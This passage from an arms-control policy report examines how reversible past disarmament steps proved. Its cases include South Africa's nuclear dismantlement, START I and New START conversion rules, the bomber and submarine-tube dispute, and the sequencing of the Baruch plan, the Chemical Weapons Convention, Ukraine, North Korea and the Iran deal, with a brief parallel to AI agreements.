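South Africa set two limits on the visits. Inspectors could not investigate the programme's foreign suppliers, because the findings might have led to people and companies in South Africa being prosecuted for breaking sanctions. They also could not ask about the aircraft and missiles meant to carry the weapons. Kelley thinks the limits were reasonable and did little harm. But according to South African History Online, some researchers still doubt that South Africa fully disclosed its uranium production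 or its foreign help. The first limit kept the IAEA from settling the question of foreign help. Heinonen (2016) points out in *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons programs* that no international body verified the end of South Africa's chemical and biological weapons programmes.

The IAEA monitored some of the programme's former equipment until 2004. It did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

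### What the destroyed documents did

South Africa destroyed an estimated 12,000 documents about the programme, according to South African History Online. One later explanation was that the government wanted to stop any successor from rebuilding the weapons. Negotiations towards majority rule had begun, and some American and British officials believed de Klerk did not want the African National Congress to inherit a nuclear arsenal. Most people involved in the decision denied this.

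The destruction probably did little to prevent rebuilding. In 1993 South Africa claimed to have destroyed everything, including drawings and software, according to *South Africa: New IAEA Role Developing*, a bulletin written during the visits. Kelley describes a more haphazard process in which the engineers in charge paid little attention to computer programs, hardly examined the Atomic Energy Corporation's records, and rewrote some documents to preserve commercially useful knowledge. The gun-type design is also so simple that the United States used it at Hiroshima without testing it first.

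Verification suffered more, although the most important records survived. The government gave the IAEA thousands of pages of uranium production records, which inspectors needed to calculate the uranium balance. To investigate research on more advanced weapons, they had to rely much more on interviews. Kelley's first lesson for future cases is that nobody should destroy evidence before inspectors have analysed it thoroughly. A state that wants to make rebuilding harder could still destroy its weapon designs after inspectors have finished, as long as it keeps its production records.

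The IAEA then lost much of its evidence. In Vienna, it kept the detailed records of the 1993 visits and did not share them with any government. By 2004 staff could find almost none of them. Some turned up in 2008, but a file clerk destroyed them the following year.

### What South Africa kept

South Africa melted down the uranium from its weapons but did not dilute it. Any state that complies with its IAEA inspection agreement may hold such material, so South Africa kept hundreds of kilograms and has used it to produce medical isotopes under regular inspection. BusinessTech, a South African news site, reported on a 2015 investigation that found the remaining stock could fuel about six bombs. The stock was stored in a former silver vault at the Pelindaba nuclear research centre.

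Many of the people who had built the weapons were looking for work. Advena, a new laboratory meant for more advanced weapons, laid off half its staff in 1991. Kelley judged that Somchem, an ammunition plant near Cape Town, still had the test facilities, computer programs and experienced staff to start a new weapons programme quickly. He also reports that in 1993 Circle was making magnets suitable for enrichment centrifuges. These may have helped the network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, which supplied nuclear technology to Libya and Iran. A 1993 law made it a crime for South Africans to help develop nuclear weapons.

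South Africa does not fit neatly at any level of the five-level scale of irreversibility that Cliff and colleagues use. It destroyed its weapons and accepted monitoring of all its nuclear facilities, but it kept the uranium that a state at level 3 would give up. It also closed both its enrichment plants, which is part of level 4. The second plant, which made fuel for power stations, closed in 1995 because it was too expensive to run. At the time, the Atomic Energy Corporation was building a laser enrichment project, under inspection, in part of the plant that had made uranium for the weapons. While the uranium remained, closing the plants did little to slow any return to a small arsenal.

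There appears to be no published estimate of how long South Africa would need to rebuild, but its history gives a rough idea. The government approved the development of a nuclear explosive in 1974, and scientists completed a full-scale device, without its enriched uranium, in 1977. Producing the uranium took longer. Construction of the first enrichment plant began in 1971, and operators first withdrew highly enriched uranium in January 1978. A new programme could skip enrichment and might produce a crude device within about three years, perhaps much sooner. A dependable weapon could take longer, since a trial around 1982 exposed a serious safety defect in the bomb and engineers did not complete a usable one until 1988. Cost would be a small obstacle, since Stumpf puts the cost of the whole original programme at less than $200 million at 1995 exchange rates.

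### Why South Africa has stayed disarmed

If South Africa could rebuild its weapons in a few years, the loss of its hardware cannot explain why it has not tried in more than three decades. In *Staying the course*, Pretorius (2024) explains this through path dependence, in which an early choice makes some later choices easier and others harder. She argues that policymakers have kept to disarmament partly because of its costs and benefits and partly because of norms, or shared beliefs about how a state should behave. On this view, politics, institutions and national identity have mattered as much as the destruction of the weapons.

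The record since 1991 fits her argument. The government elected in 1994 inherited the uranium and could have rearmed, but within months it adopted a policy against weapons of mass destruction. South Africa helped create the Treaty of Pelindaba, which makes Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone, and in 2019 it ratified the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Each commitment gave later governments more to lose by rearming.

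The changed security situation could also explain why South Africa has not rearmed. It had built the weapons while fighting a war in Angola against forces backed by Cuba and the Soviet Union. By the early 1990s Cuban troops were leaving Angola, Namibia was independent and the Soviet Union was gone. *Role of moral foundations in the nuclear disarmament of South Africa* (Das, 2022) includes the end of the Soviet threat among the standard explanations for the decision to disarm, along with the country's isolation over apartheid and American pressure. No comparable threat has appeared since, so South Africa would have had little reason to rearm whatever its institutions or beliefs. Whether these would prevent rearmament under a serious new threat has not been tested.

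The uranium South Africa kept is better evidence for Pretorius's argument, because the absence of a threat doesn't explain why the country has refused American requests to give it up. She says policymakers think it is enough to take the material out of military use and put it under inspection. They would give up the uranium and the right to enrich more only as part of a wider move that included the nuclear-armed states. This view of disarmament discourages them from building weapons, but also from giving up more on their own. A more suspicious observer could see the refusal as a way to keep the option of rebuilding weapons.

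### What rivals could learn from it

South Africa had no rival disarming alongside it, so its case offers little evidence about the temptation to keep some weapons while the other side destroys its own. It also gave up weapons it hardly wanted. The government had decided in 1985 to stop at seven devices, and Kelley thinks the armed forces probably saw them as a liability.

Rival states could not easily copy South Africa's method, because each would want to watch the other's dismantlement as it happened. South Africa dismantled its weapons in secret and disclosed them three years after the order to dismantle them. It could do this because no other state was waiting for proof before destroying its own weapons.

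The uranium balance would be useful to rivals, but its errors grow with the size of the stock. A 1 per cent uncertainty in the 500 tonnes of weapons uranium that Russia agreed to dilute would be 5 tonnes, enough for about 90 bombs of the South African type. States with large arsenals would therefore need other ways to look for hidden material, however good their records were.

Trust also affected how much South Africa could keep. When Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, the United States removed even a storage cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, the gas used for enrichment. Treatment between rivals would probably be closer to Libya's, and each would want the other's uranium diluted or removed early.

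## Conversion and elimination compared under START I and New START

The United States and Russia cut their long-range nuclear forces as rivals, and each insisted on seeing what the other had destroyed. They twice negotiated detailed rules on what counts as getting rid of a weapon. START I, signed in July 1991, relied mostly on elimination. New START, signed in 2010, relied much more on conversion and let each side choose its own method. That treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and the US Air Force has since said it could return its converted bombers to nuclear use.

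Both treaties covered the vehicles that carry nuclear warheads over long distances: intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in underground silos or on large trucks and railcars, missiles launched from submarines, and heavy bombers. Like the INF Treaty, neither required the parties to destroy warheads. START I allowed each side 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the text in NTI's *START I Treaty*. Each side had started with well over 2,000.

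### What START I did to each kind of weapon

Silos cannot be moved, so their owner destroyed them in place and the other side checked by satellite. FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis* explains that bombers, submarines and mobile launchers had to go to designated sites. The main requirements come from the US State Department's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items Subject* (1996).

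| Item | What crews had to do | Time allowed | How the other side checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silo | Remove or destroy the door, then dig out the top 8 metres or blast the top 6 | 180 days | By satellite, during the work and for 90 days afterwards |
| Submarine launch tubes | Remove the whole missile section, or cut out the tubes and the hull around them | 270 days for the section, 180 for the tubes | By satellite, during the work and, if crews cut out the tubes, for at least 10 days after notice of completion |
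| Heavy bomber | Cut off the tail, remove the wings and cut the fuselage in two | 60 days | By satellite for 90 days afterwards, or until an inspection |
| Road-mobile launcher | Cut up the frame that raises the missile, and cut at least 78 centimetres off the back of the vehicle | No limit given | Inspectors watched |

The submarine rules were the most drastic. A navy could return a submarine to service only after fitting a replacement section without ballistic missile tubes, and the converted submarine had to look different from a missile submarine in satellite images. If crews cut out the tubes, they also had to cut each one in half and leave the pieces in the open beside the submarine. Cuts through a bomber's tail and fuselage, like those through INF launchers, had to avoid the joints.

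A state got credit for eliminating bombers and submarine launch tubes before it had finished the work. A bomber stopped counting as soon as crews removed its tail, and a submarine's tubes stopped counting once crews removed their hatches and outer coverings, although removing the tubes themselves could take several more months. A silo, however, counted until crews had destroyed it.

Eliminating a mobile launcher left most of its truck intact, and crews destroyed the missiles it had carried, much as under the INF Treaty. The protocol has no procedure for destroying missiles from silos or submarines, so their owner could store them.

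The United States cut up about 365 B-52 bombers in the Arizona desert. It also paid for much of the work in the former Soviet republics through the Nunn–Lugar programme. Crews there destroyed nearly 500 silos, a similar number of submarine launch tubes and about 150 bombers over roughly two decades.

START I set a separate limit of 154 deployed "heavy" ICBMs for each country. In practice, this limit applied only to the Soviet SS-18, the largest missile on either side, which could carry ten warheads. The Soviet Union had 308 SS-18s, so it had to give up half of them. About a third of the 308 were in Kazakhstan, which gave up all of its share after the Soviet Union broke apart.

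START II, signed in 1993, would have eliminated all SS-18 missiles but allowed Russia to convert up to 90 of their silos for smaller missiles. Russia would have had to pour five metres of concrete into the bottom of each silo and fix a ring too narrow for an SS-18 at the top. Reversing the conversion would have meant breaking out the concrete and cutting away the ring. START II never entered into force, and Russia kept many of its remaining SS-18s for years. The design is still evidence that conversion can be nearly as hard to reverse as elimination if the parties are willing to pay for it.

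### Why the parties allowed conversion

Heavy bombers can also drop ordinary bombs, so an air force that has to destroy one loses conventional capability too. START I therefore let a state convert heavy bombers instead of destroying them. Technicians had to alter the weapons bays, and remove or alter the attachment points under the wings and body, so that the aircraft could no longer carry nuclear weapons. The bomber then stayed at a viewing site for up to 20 days while the other side decided whether to inspect it.

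The problem is general. Mayhew and colleagues point out that almost every delivery vehicle can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, which makes it hard to expect states to dismantle them all. Drafters of AI agreements will face the same problem with data centres, which run ordinary software as well as train AI models.

START I did not offer a choice between conversion and elimination for submarine tubes. The US Navy refitted four Ohio-class submarines to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles but left the original tubes in the hull, and the submarines still counted under START I as if they carried ballistic missiles.

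Russia had worried about converted bombers long before New START. In 1997 the American and Russian presidents agreed at Helsinki to look for ways to make deep cuts irreversible, including measures to prevent a rapid increase in warheads. *Nuclear Arms Reduction*, a study from the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies at MIPT, a Moscow technical university, argued that this wording entitled Russia to bring up the danger that the United States would quickly rearm its bombers.

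Mayhew and Sokov, however, write in *Understanding the Principle of Irreversibility* that START I's verification system proved cumbersome and expensive, and that the parties negotiated a more streamlined one for New START, signed in 2010. Russia had reportedly also complained about the cost of START I's elimination and conversion procedures, which would make it partly responsible for the looser rules it later objected to.

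New START lists several ways to convert a launch tube, any one of which is enough. The owner can make the tube too short or too narrow for its smallest missile, which is close to the START II approach, or remove equipment that the tube needs for a launch. The treaty also added the option of filling silos with earth or gravel instead of digging or blasting them out. A converted tube or bomber is no longer counted.

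Under New START, the other side must be able to "confirm the results of the conversion". If the procedure is ambiguous, the owner has to give a demonstration. The treaty has no provision for what happens if the demonstration does not convince the other side.

### A hundred disputed weapons

New START limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. Both countries had to meet these limits by February 2018, and both said they had. But TASS reported that Russia's Foreign Ministry objected to the United States excluding 56 launchers for the submarine-launched Trident II missile and 41 B-52H bombers after changes that Russia could not confirm. Russia also objected that the United States had left out four silos by calling them "training silos", a category that the treaty does not contain.

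The 56 launchers were four of the 24 tubes on each of 14 Ohio-class submarines. The Navy had removed the gas generator that pushes the missile out of each tube and bolted the cover shut. On the bombers, according to *САЩ увеличават с 65% основния си флот от бомбардировачи с ядрено оръжие* in the Bulgarian newspaper Trud, technicians removed an interconnection box, some cable connectors and the switch that enables nuclear weapons. They mounted a plate to block installation of a new switch and sealed the loose cables. The newspaper considers all of this easy to reverse.

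The American government did not dispute that the Navy could reopen the tubes. It argued that New START never requires a conversion to be irreversible, and that Russian inspectors could keep checking, for as long as the treaty lasted, that the tubes were still disabled. Russia replied that it had a right to confirm the result but could not. In Russia's view, a tube that could hold a missile again after a modest repair was still a launcher.

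The list of procedures allows an owner to disable a tube by removing equipment, so the United States seems to have followed the rules on method. But Russia has the better case on the purpose of those rules, because New START counted empty tubes, and a tube that lacks only a gas generator is not very different from an empty one. The United States could have avoided the argument by narrowing the tubes, but that would have cost more and made the conversion irreversible.

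The United States had declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers, so counting the 101 disputed items would have put it about an eighth over the limit. In the *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2023), Russia was still complaining about "over 100" excluded systems in a treaty that set the balance to within a single weapon. Its complaint about the training silos was weaker, since they were replicas that could not launch anything.

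By then the inspections on which the American argument rested had stopped. Russia halted them in 2022, claiming that American sanctions made it too difficult to comply with that part of the treaty, according to JURIST's *Russia not resuming New START inspections despite renewed US treaty violation claims* (2023). Russia said the restrictions kept its own inspectors from working freely in the United States and so gave the Americans an advantage. In February 2023 it suspended the treaty. The Americans then had a similar problem, because they could not confirm that Russia had kept to the limits in 2024, according to a State Department report described in CISAC's *Conversation on high ceilings*.

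For more than three years, therefore, Russian inspectors could not check the tubes even though New START was still in force. Russia was largely responsible for this, but the episode shows that the inspections a reversible conversion depends on can stop well before the treaty ends. If the Navy had narrowed the tubes, Russia would have had less need to inspect them again.

The dispute did not end the treaty. In 2017 the two governments reportedly considered issuing a joint statement that they disagreed. In 2018 a senior Russian diplomat said they could discuss an extension only once the United States had fully returned to compliance, yet Russia agreed to a five-year extension in February 2021. Russia stopped cooperating only after it invaded Ukraine, and its 2023 statement has more about American hostility than about launch tubes.

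### What has come back since the treaty expired

President Putin proposed in September 2025 that both sides keep to the limits for another year, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia claims US 'ignored' offers to extend nuclear arms control agreement* (2026). President Trump turned down an informal extension. He wants a new treaty that would also cover China, according to El Español's *Los planes de rearme nuclear de EEUU tras el fin del tratado* (2026). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast recorded two days after the treaty expired, mention reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Such a deal would have run out in August.

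Bombers are the clearest case. The Air Force has 76 B-52Hs, of which 30 carry only conventional weapons. The 41 aircraft that Russia complained about probably included some in desert storage. In February 2026, the Air Force's Global Strike Command said it was ready to restore the whole fleet to nuclear use, which would increase the number of nuclear-capable B-52Hs by 65 per cent. Congress has allowed this but has not required it or set a schedule. There had been no formal decision when Dir.bg's *САЩ обмислят пълна ядрена способност на всички B-52* reported on the plans that month.

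The Air Force estimates that restoring nuclear capability to some of its B-52s would cost $4.5 million (Albon, 2024). If that covers all 30 converted aircraft, it comes to $150,000 each, which is very little for a large military aircraft. The full cost of a larger nuclear bomber force would be higher, because the crews would also need training and the bases would need secure storage for warheads.

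The status of the submarines is less clear. The Navy "could" reopen the four tubes on each boat, according to Il Giornale's *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico*. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported on 10 February that the Navy had already begun to put more missiles on some submarines. That report needs confirmation, because it called the missiles ICBMs, which submarines do not carry, and other outlets described the step only as a possibility. The 56 tubes could hold missiles with up to 448 warheads, at eight per missile. There seems to be no public estimate of the cost of reopening them.

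The largest reserve needs no conversion. The Air Force has 400 Minuteman III missiles in silos, each with a single warhead, although the missile originally carried up to three. Global Strike Command says it still has the equipment and training to load several. Returning to three on every missile would add 800 warheads, but some missiles would need a new warhead carrier, and the Air Force would have to find enough suitable warheads in storage. Dir.bg says it is unclear how long this would take or what it would cost. The United States had removed the other warheads and stored them, a step even easier to reverse than the disputed conversions.

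The effect on Russia began before the treaty expired. In July 2024, when reporters asked about the possible return of B-52Hs to nuclear use, deputy foreign minister Sergey Ryabkov said Russia should prepare for negative scenarios, including an American build-up, according to TASS's *Russia assumes US will continue nuclear escalation, to plan accordingly* (2024). A rival that expects an easy reversal has reason to plan for it while the agreement is still in force. Russian officials say they will keep to the old limits unless the United States exceeds them first.

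### What an eliminated weapon costs to replace

The Navy's new submarines give the best comparison for replacing launch tubes that have been removed. According to Military Times' *Navy awards $76.6 billion for Virginia, Columbia-class submarines* (2026), the Navy is paying $29.5 billion for five Columbia-class boats, or $5.9 billion each. Construction of the class began in 2020, and the Navy expects the first boat in 2028, a year late. Each boat will have 16 tubes. If the Navy had cut out the 56 disputed tubes, replacing them on new submarines would take three and a half boats and cost about $21 billion.

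This overstates the difference somewhat. A new submarine lasts for decades and does much more than replace a few tubes. The Ohio class is nearing retirement, and a reopened tube will retire with it. The Navy is also buying the new boats anyway. But even if the repair were very expensive, reopening would still be far cheaper than replacement.

The gap is even wider for bombers. The United States stopped building B-52s in 1962 and has no production line to reopen. Its next bomber, the B-21, costs roughly $700 million, several thousand times the estimate for restoring one B-52H. The B-21 is also a different, more modern weapon, and an air force that had lost 30 old bombers might well decide not to replace them.

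Most of this difference comes from whether the weapons were converted or eliminated. Under the same treaty limit, the United States could have bombers that need new switches to be restored, or it could have scrap metal. It chose between the methods for political reasons, since Washington wanted to keep its bombers and submarines and both governments wanted cheaper rules. Whether to restore the bombers now is also a political decision. The Air Force could afford to do it many times over, so cost will not be the reason if it does not.

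### Uranium that Russia sold and plutonium that it kept

The two countries also agreed to dispose of surplus weapons material. The 1993 uranium agreement covered 500 tonnes of Russian weapons-grade material, and Russia completed the work in 2013, at an average of 25 tonnes a year. The 2000 plutonium agreement covered 34 tonnes on each side, but Russia suspended it in 2016 and formally left in 2025, before the work was done.

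Some of the contrast comes from the materials. Enriching diluted uranium again would be a serious obstacle for most countries, but only a moderate one for Russia, which has some of the world's largest enrichment plants. Shipping the diluted uranium out of Russia gave stronger protection. Mayhew and Sokov count it as irreversibly gone once American power stations had used it as fuel.

Plutonium has no equivalent, because chemists can separate it from whatever it is mixed with. The agreement called for each side to turn its plutonium into reactor fuel or immobilize it with highly radioactive waste. After the American fuel plant ran far over budget, the United States proposed mixing its plutonium with a secret material that makes recovery difficult and burying the mixture deep underground. Russia objected that the Americans could dig up the mixture and recover the plutonium, and the two sides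 never resolved the dispute.

There was no agreed standard that could have settled it. Since the 1960s, the IAEA has stopped monitoring nuclear material once it is "practically irrecoverable". Its members recognised early on that some recovery might be technically possible but too expensive. According to Mayhew and colleagues, later attempts to define this in precise technical criteria failed because waste comes in too many forms and concentrations. The question is harder for weapons plutonium, because a government that wants bombs may not mind the expense.

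Money also helped the uranium programme. Russia earned income from each delivery when its government badly needed it, and American power companies got usable fuel. Disposing of plutonium cost both governments a great deal and gave them little they could sell.

The role of politics is clearest in the timing. The uranium agreement survived quarrels over Kosovo and Georgia and ended a few months before Russia annexed Crimea. The two countries were still arguing over methods for the plutonium programme when relations collapsed. When Putin suspended it, his conditions for resuming included an end to American sanctions and a smaller American military presence in eastern Europe, neither of which concerned plutonium disposal. Even a method that satisfied Russia's scientists would probably not have saved the plutonium agreement by then.

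Yet the method had helped bring it to that point. The uranium programme could start quickly because it used existing plants, and each delivery was permanent. The plutonium programme needed new plants first, so it spent the years of relatively good relations preparing. If it had disposed of even two tonnes a year from 2000, it would have been nearly finished when Russia suspended it.

American and Russian officials sometimes used "irreversible" for arrangements much weaker than conversion or elimination. In 1994, a joint working group took it to mean that neither country would use surplus material to build new weapons, and it approved storing plutonium pits under monitoring as one method. The owner could put such a pit back in a warhead once the monitors had left.

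In 1996 the two countries and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to find a way to monitor such material without revealing weapon designs. The specialists devised a workable method for plutonium but left the question of irreversibility open. New administrations in Washington and Moscow lost interest, and the initiative ended in 2002.

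## Who destroys first: order and reciprocity in past agreements

The United States and Russia both had missiles to destroy, so each could check whether the other was doing its share. In many agreements, only one side has anything to destroy. The other offers something in return, such as money, fuel, an end to sanctions or a promise not to attack, and the two have to agree who goes first. Going first is most dangerous for a state that can't reverse its own step when the other side can take back what it gives.

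### The Baruch and Gromyko plans

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it had very few. Its delegate to a new United Nations commission, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), put control before disarmament. Once the system was operating effectively, with punishments that no great power could veto, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share its knowledge of how to produce atomic energy. The plan would take effect in stages, but Baruch gave no dates for them.

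Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later by proposing the opposite order. His draft convention, which he quoted two years later at the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), required states to destroy all their atomic weapons within three months of its entry into force, then gave them another three months to pass laws punishing violators. Gromyko said inspection could supplement the ban, but that it made no sense to set up controls before states agreed on what to prohibit.

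Baruch's order of steps was unacceptable to the Soviet Union because it required the Soviets to give up something valuable at the start. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, which would have revealed secrets while the United States gave up little. The Americans could then have abandoned the process halfway, having given up almost nothing, which they call a "hidden U.S. veto". A state can't make the location of its uranium mines secret again once inspectors know it. Gromyko also complained that the plan detailed the inspection of raw materials but set no date for inspecting the plants that made nuclear fuel, which in 1946 were American.

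Under the sequence Gromyko proposed, the United States would have destroyed its whole arsenal in three months, before any inspectors began looking for secret programmes. The Soviet Union had no bombs to destroy, but it did have a secret programme. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin had launched a crash effort to build the bomb in August 1945.

However, the United States would have given up less than it appeared to. The obligations Gromyko quoted covered weapons but not the plants that produced their uranium and plutonium. Baruch estimated that another country would need several years to build a bomb from nothing, but perhaps 12 months if it seized a working plant. By those estimates, the United States could have rearmed before the Soviet Union built its first bomb.

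Some planners tried to avoid the problem. A State Department plan of December 1945 let the process move to a new stage before the last one was complete. The report on which Baruch based his proposal would have spread the authority's plants among several countries, so that no state would gain a great advantage if the system collapsed, and Baruch kept this idea. It prepares for a state's exit by leaving many countries able to make bombs, rather than by slowing all of them down. In 1948 the Soviet Union offered to bring the ban and the controls into force at the same time, but the American side still wanted control first. As a speaker in the UN General Assembly put it, a country with the bomb would not have to destroy it until satisfied that no other country could make one.

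A better order of steps would probably not have saved the 1946 talks on international atomic control. Zaidi and Dafoe consider their failure overdetermined, since by mid-1946 the American administration had given up on international control and both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. The commission adopted Baruch's proposals in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked them. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949.

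### Equal percentages for chemical weapons

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention had an easier problem, because both of the largest possessors had stocks to destroy. Under the treaty text in OPCW's *A. Declarations*, the order of destruction takes into account states' interest in "undiminished security during the destruction period". The order is also meant to build confidence early, let states gain experience gradually, and work for any mix of weapons. The treaty divides each stockpile into three categories.

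| Category | What it contains | Latest start | Deadline | Required pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons based on the most tightly controlled chemicals, such as sarin and mustard agent | Year 2 | Year 10 | 1 per cent by year 3, 20 by year 5, 45 by year 7 |
| 2 | Weapons based on other toxic chemicals | Year 1 | Year 5 | Equal amounts each year |
| 3 | Empty munitions and special equipment | Year 1 | Year 5 | Equal amounts each year |

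States therefore gave up their less dangerous weapons first. The percentages applied to each state's own stock, so the ratio between two possessors stayed the same while the gap in tonnes narrowed. If Russia had 40,000 tonnes and the United States 30,000, all in category 1, the gap would shrink from 10,000 tonnes to 8,000 when each had destroyed 20 per cent, and to 5,500 at 45 per cent. The text calls this "levelling out".

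It also closes some loopholes. A binary weapon keeps two chemicals apart until it is used. A state must reduce both in proportion, so it cannot meet a target by destroying only one. A state that gets an extension of one intermediate deadline must still meet the next in full.

In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their chemical weapons stocks to 5,000 tonnes each, rather than by an equal percentage, but the agreement never took effect. The United States also wanted to keep 2 per cent of its stock until every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. It dropped this demand in 1991.

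The two countries did not keep pace. Russia lacked money and destruction plants, and it reached 1 per cent only in April 2003, three years late. The United States had passed 20 per cent in 2001. For several years, the United States was destroying thousands of tonnes while Russia had barely begun, which the schedule was supposed to prevent. The United States carried on anyway because it considered its stock obsolete and had little to fear from being ahead. A schedule of equal percentages has yet to be tested between rivals who still want the weapons they are giving up.

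### Ukraine's warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, more than Britain, France and China had combined. Russian officers kept control of the launch codes. By May 1992, Ukraine had let Russia remove thousands of shorter-range weapons, but it wanted something in return for the long-range warheads.

In January 1994 the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed that Ukraine would send the nuclear warheads on its territory to Russia for dismantling, and that Russia would send back fuel for Ukrainian nuclear power stations. As a first step, Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads within ten months, and Russia would send fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in the same period. The United States advanced Russia $60 million to start the deliveries. The last warhead left Ukraine by 1 June 1996.

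The exchange worked because each side could see what it was getting and could stop if the other side stopped. The political part of the bargain had no such protection. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have obliged the United States to defend Ukraine. The signatories had to consult one another if a dispute arose.

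Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, nearly 18 years after the last nuclear warhead left Ukraine. It did not attend the consultations that Ukraine requested, and in February 2022 it invaded the rest of the country. Britain and the United States, which had not promised to fight, sent weapons but did not fight.

The common view that Ukraine gave up real protection for written promises assumes it could have kept a working nuclear arsenal. Bill Clinton, who had signed the memorandum, said in 2023 that he felt a personal stake because he had persuaded Ukraine to disarm, and that Russia would not have attacked a nuclear-armed Ukraine. When it agreed to disarm, Ukraine did not control the launch codes, had no plants for enriching uranium or servicing warheads, and was going through an economic collapse. It had skilled engineers and a factory that made long-range missiles, so it might have overcome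 these problems in time. But both Moscow and Washington would have opposed the effort, and Russia might have intervened much sooner.

Ukraine also gave its weapons to Russia, the neighbour it had most reason to fear. In 1999 it handed over 11 heavy bombers and several hundred cruise missiles to settle gas debts, and Ukrainian officials say Russia has since fired some of those missiles at Ukraine. Destroying the weapons or sending them to a third country would have been safer.

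### The cooling tower at Yongbyon

In 2005 North Korea and five other governments, including the United States, agreed to proceed by "commitment for commitment, action for action". Dividing the bargain into small exchanges would mean that neither side had to trust the other very much.

A frozen programme can restart quickly, as happened after an earlier agreement with North Korea collapsed. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea shut its plutonium-producing reactor at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. According to an evaluation quoted in *“Final and Fully Verifiable” Denuclearization* (Spoehr, 2019), the two sides kept interpreting the agreement's milestones differently. The agreement collapsed at the end of 2002, and the reactor was running again within about two months.

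North Korea shut down its Yongbyon reactor again in July 2007, when the first of a new series of oil shipments arrived. It then promised to disable the main plants at Yongbyon and declare its nuclear programme in exchange for more oil and removal from the US list of state sponsors of terrorism. On 26 June 2008 it delivered the declaration, and President George W. Bush announced that he would take the country off the list. The next day, North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of foreign television crews. The United States paid about $2.5 million towards the cost.

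The exchange soon broke down because the two sides disagreed about what each still had to do. The United States delayed taking North Korea off the list while it pressed for agreement on how to verify the declaration. North Korea stopped disabling the plants in August and began to reverse some of the work. It resumed disabling them after the United States took it off the list in October, but the talks failed in December because North Korea would not put the verification terms in writing.

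In April 2009 North Korea expelled the inspectors. It still had about 8,000 used fuel rods, and it said it had finished extracting their plutonium by the end of August. The missing cooling tower did not affect the extraction, because the rods had already been through the reactor. In April 2013 North Korea announced that it would restart the reactor. By September satellite images suggested that the reactor was running, cooled by river water through a new set of pipes.

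The cooling tower was the most visible part of the Yongbyon site and one of the easiest to do without. Shipping the fuel rods abroad would have been much less dramatic on television, but it would have kept their plutonium out of North Korean hands. The American concession was also reversible, and the United States put North Korea back on its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2017.

Plutonium was not the only route to a bomb. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a new hall of centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. It must have been developing the technology for years, so even a much better deal over the reactor would have left the uranium route open.

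### Iran performs first

The Iran nuclear deal of July 2015, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, required Iran to do almost all the early physical work. Iran made the deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. They wanted to slow two possible routes to a bomb, through uranium enriched in centrifuges and through plutonium from a reactor Iran was building at Arak. American officials estimated that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two to three months, and they designed the limits to extend this to at least a year.

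Iran had to finish its preparatory steps before any of the main sanctions ended. It shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia on 28 December 2015 and received natural uranium in return. Its remaining stock was below 300 kilograms, according to the Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, January 21*. Iran cut the number of centrifuges at Natanz, its main enrichment plant, from over 16,000 to 5,060. At Fordow, a smaller plant inside a mountain, 1,044 centrifuges stayed in place without uranium. Iran stored the machines it removed under inspectors' seals, and they served as spares.

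At Iran's Arak reactor, engineers removed the calandria, the vessel that would have held the fuel, and filled its openings with concrete. The IAEA (2016) verified that the vessel was no longer usable in a reactor. American officials said this made it nearly impossible to produce weapons-grade plutonium there (VOA News, *Iran Fills Nuclear Reactor Core with Concrete, US Says*, 2016). The vessel stayed in Iran, according to a later IAEA report. Under the deal, Iran would rebuild the reactor to a new design that produced much less plutonium.

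On 16 January 2016, only 90 days after the nuclear deal was formally adopted, the IAEA reported that Iran had completed the steps required of it. That report immediately ended the earlier United Nations sanctions (Rockwood 2016), and the United States and the European Union lifted theirs too. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the American official in charge of implementation told the Senate four months later that Iran had completed dozens of specific actions.

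### After the United States left

President Trump announced the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018. The deal was a political agreement rather than a treaty and set no notice period. The United States restored its sanctions in two stages, in August and November, ending the legal relief within six months. Iranian oil exports fell from around 2.5 million barrels a day to a fraction of that by the following summer.

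Iran stayed within the main limits for a year, hoping that Europe would make up for the lost trade. From May 2019, it abandoned them one by one.

| Step Iran had taken | What happened later |
|---|---|
| Arak calandria removed and filled with concrete | The reactor had still not operated when Israel bombed it in June 2025 |
| About 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium shipped to Russia | Iran passed the 300-kilogram limit on 1 July 2019 and had about 9.9 tonnes of enriched uranium by June 2025 |
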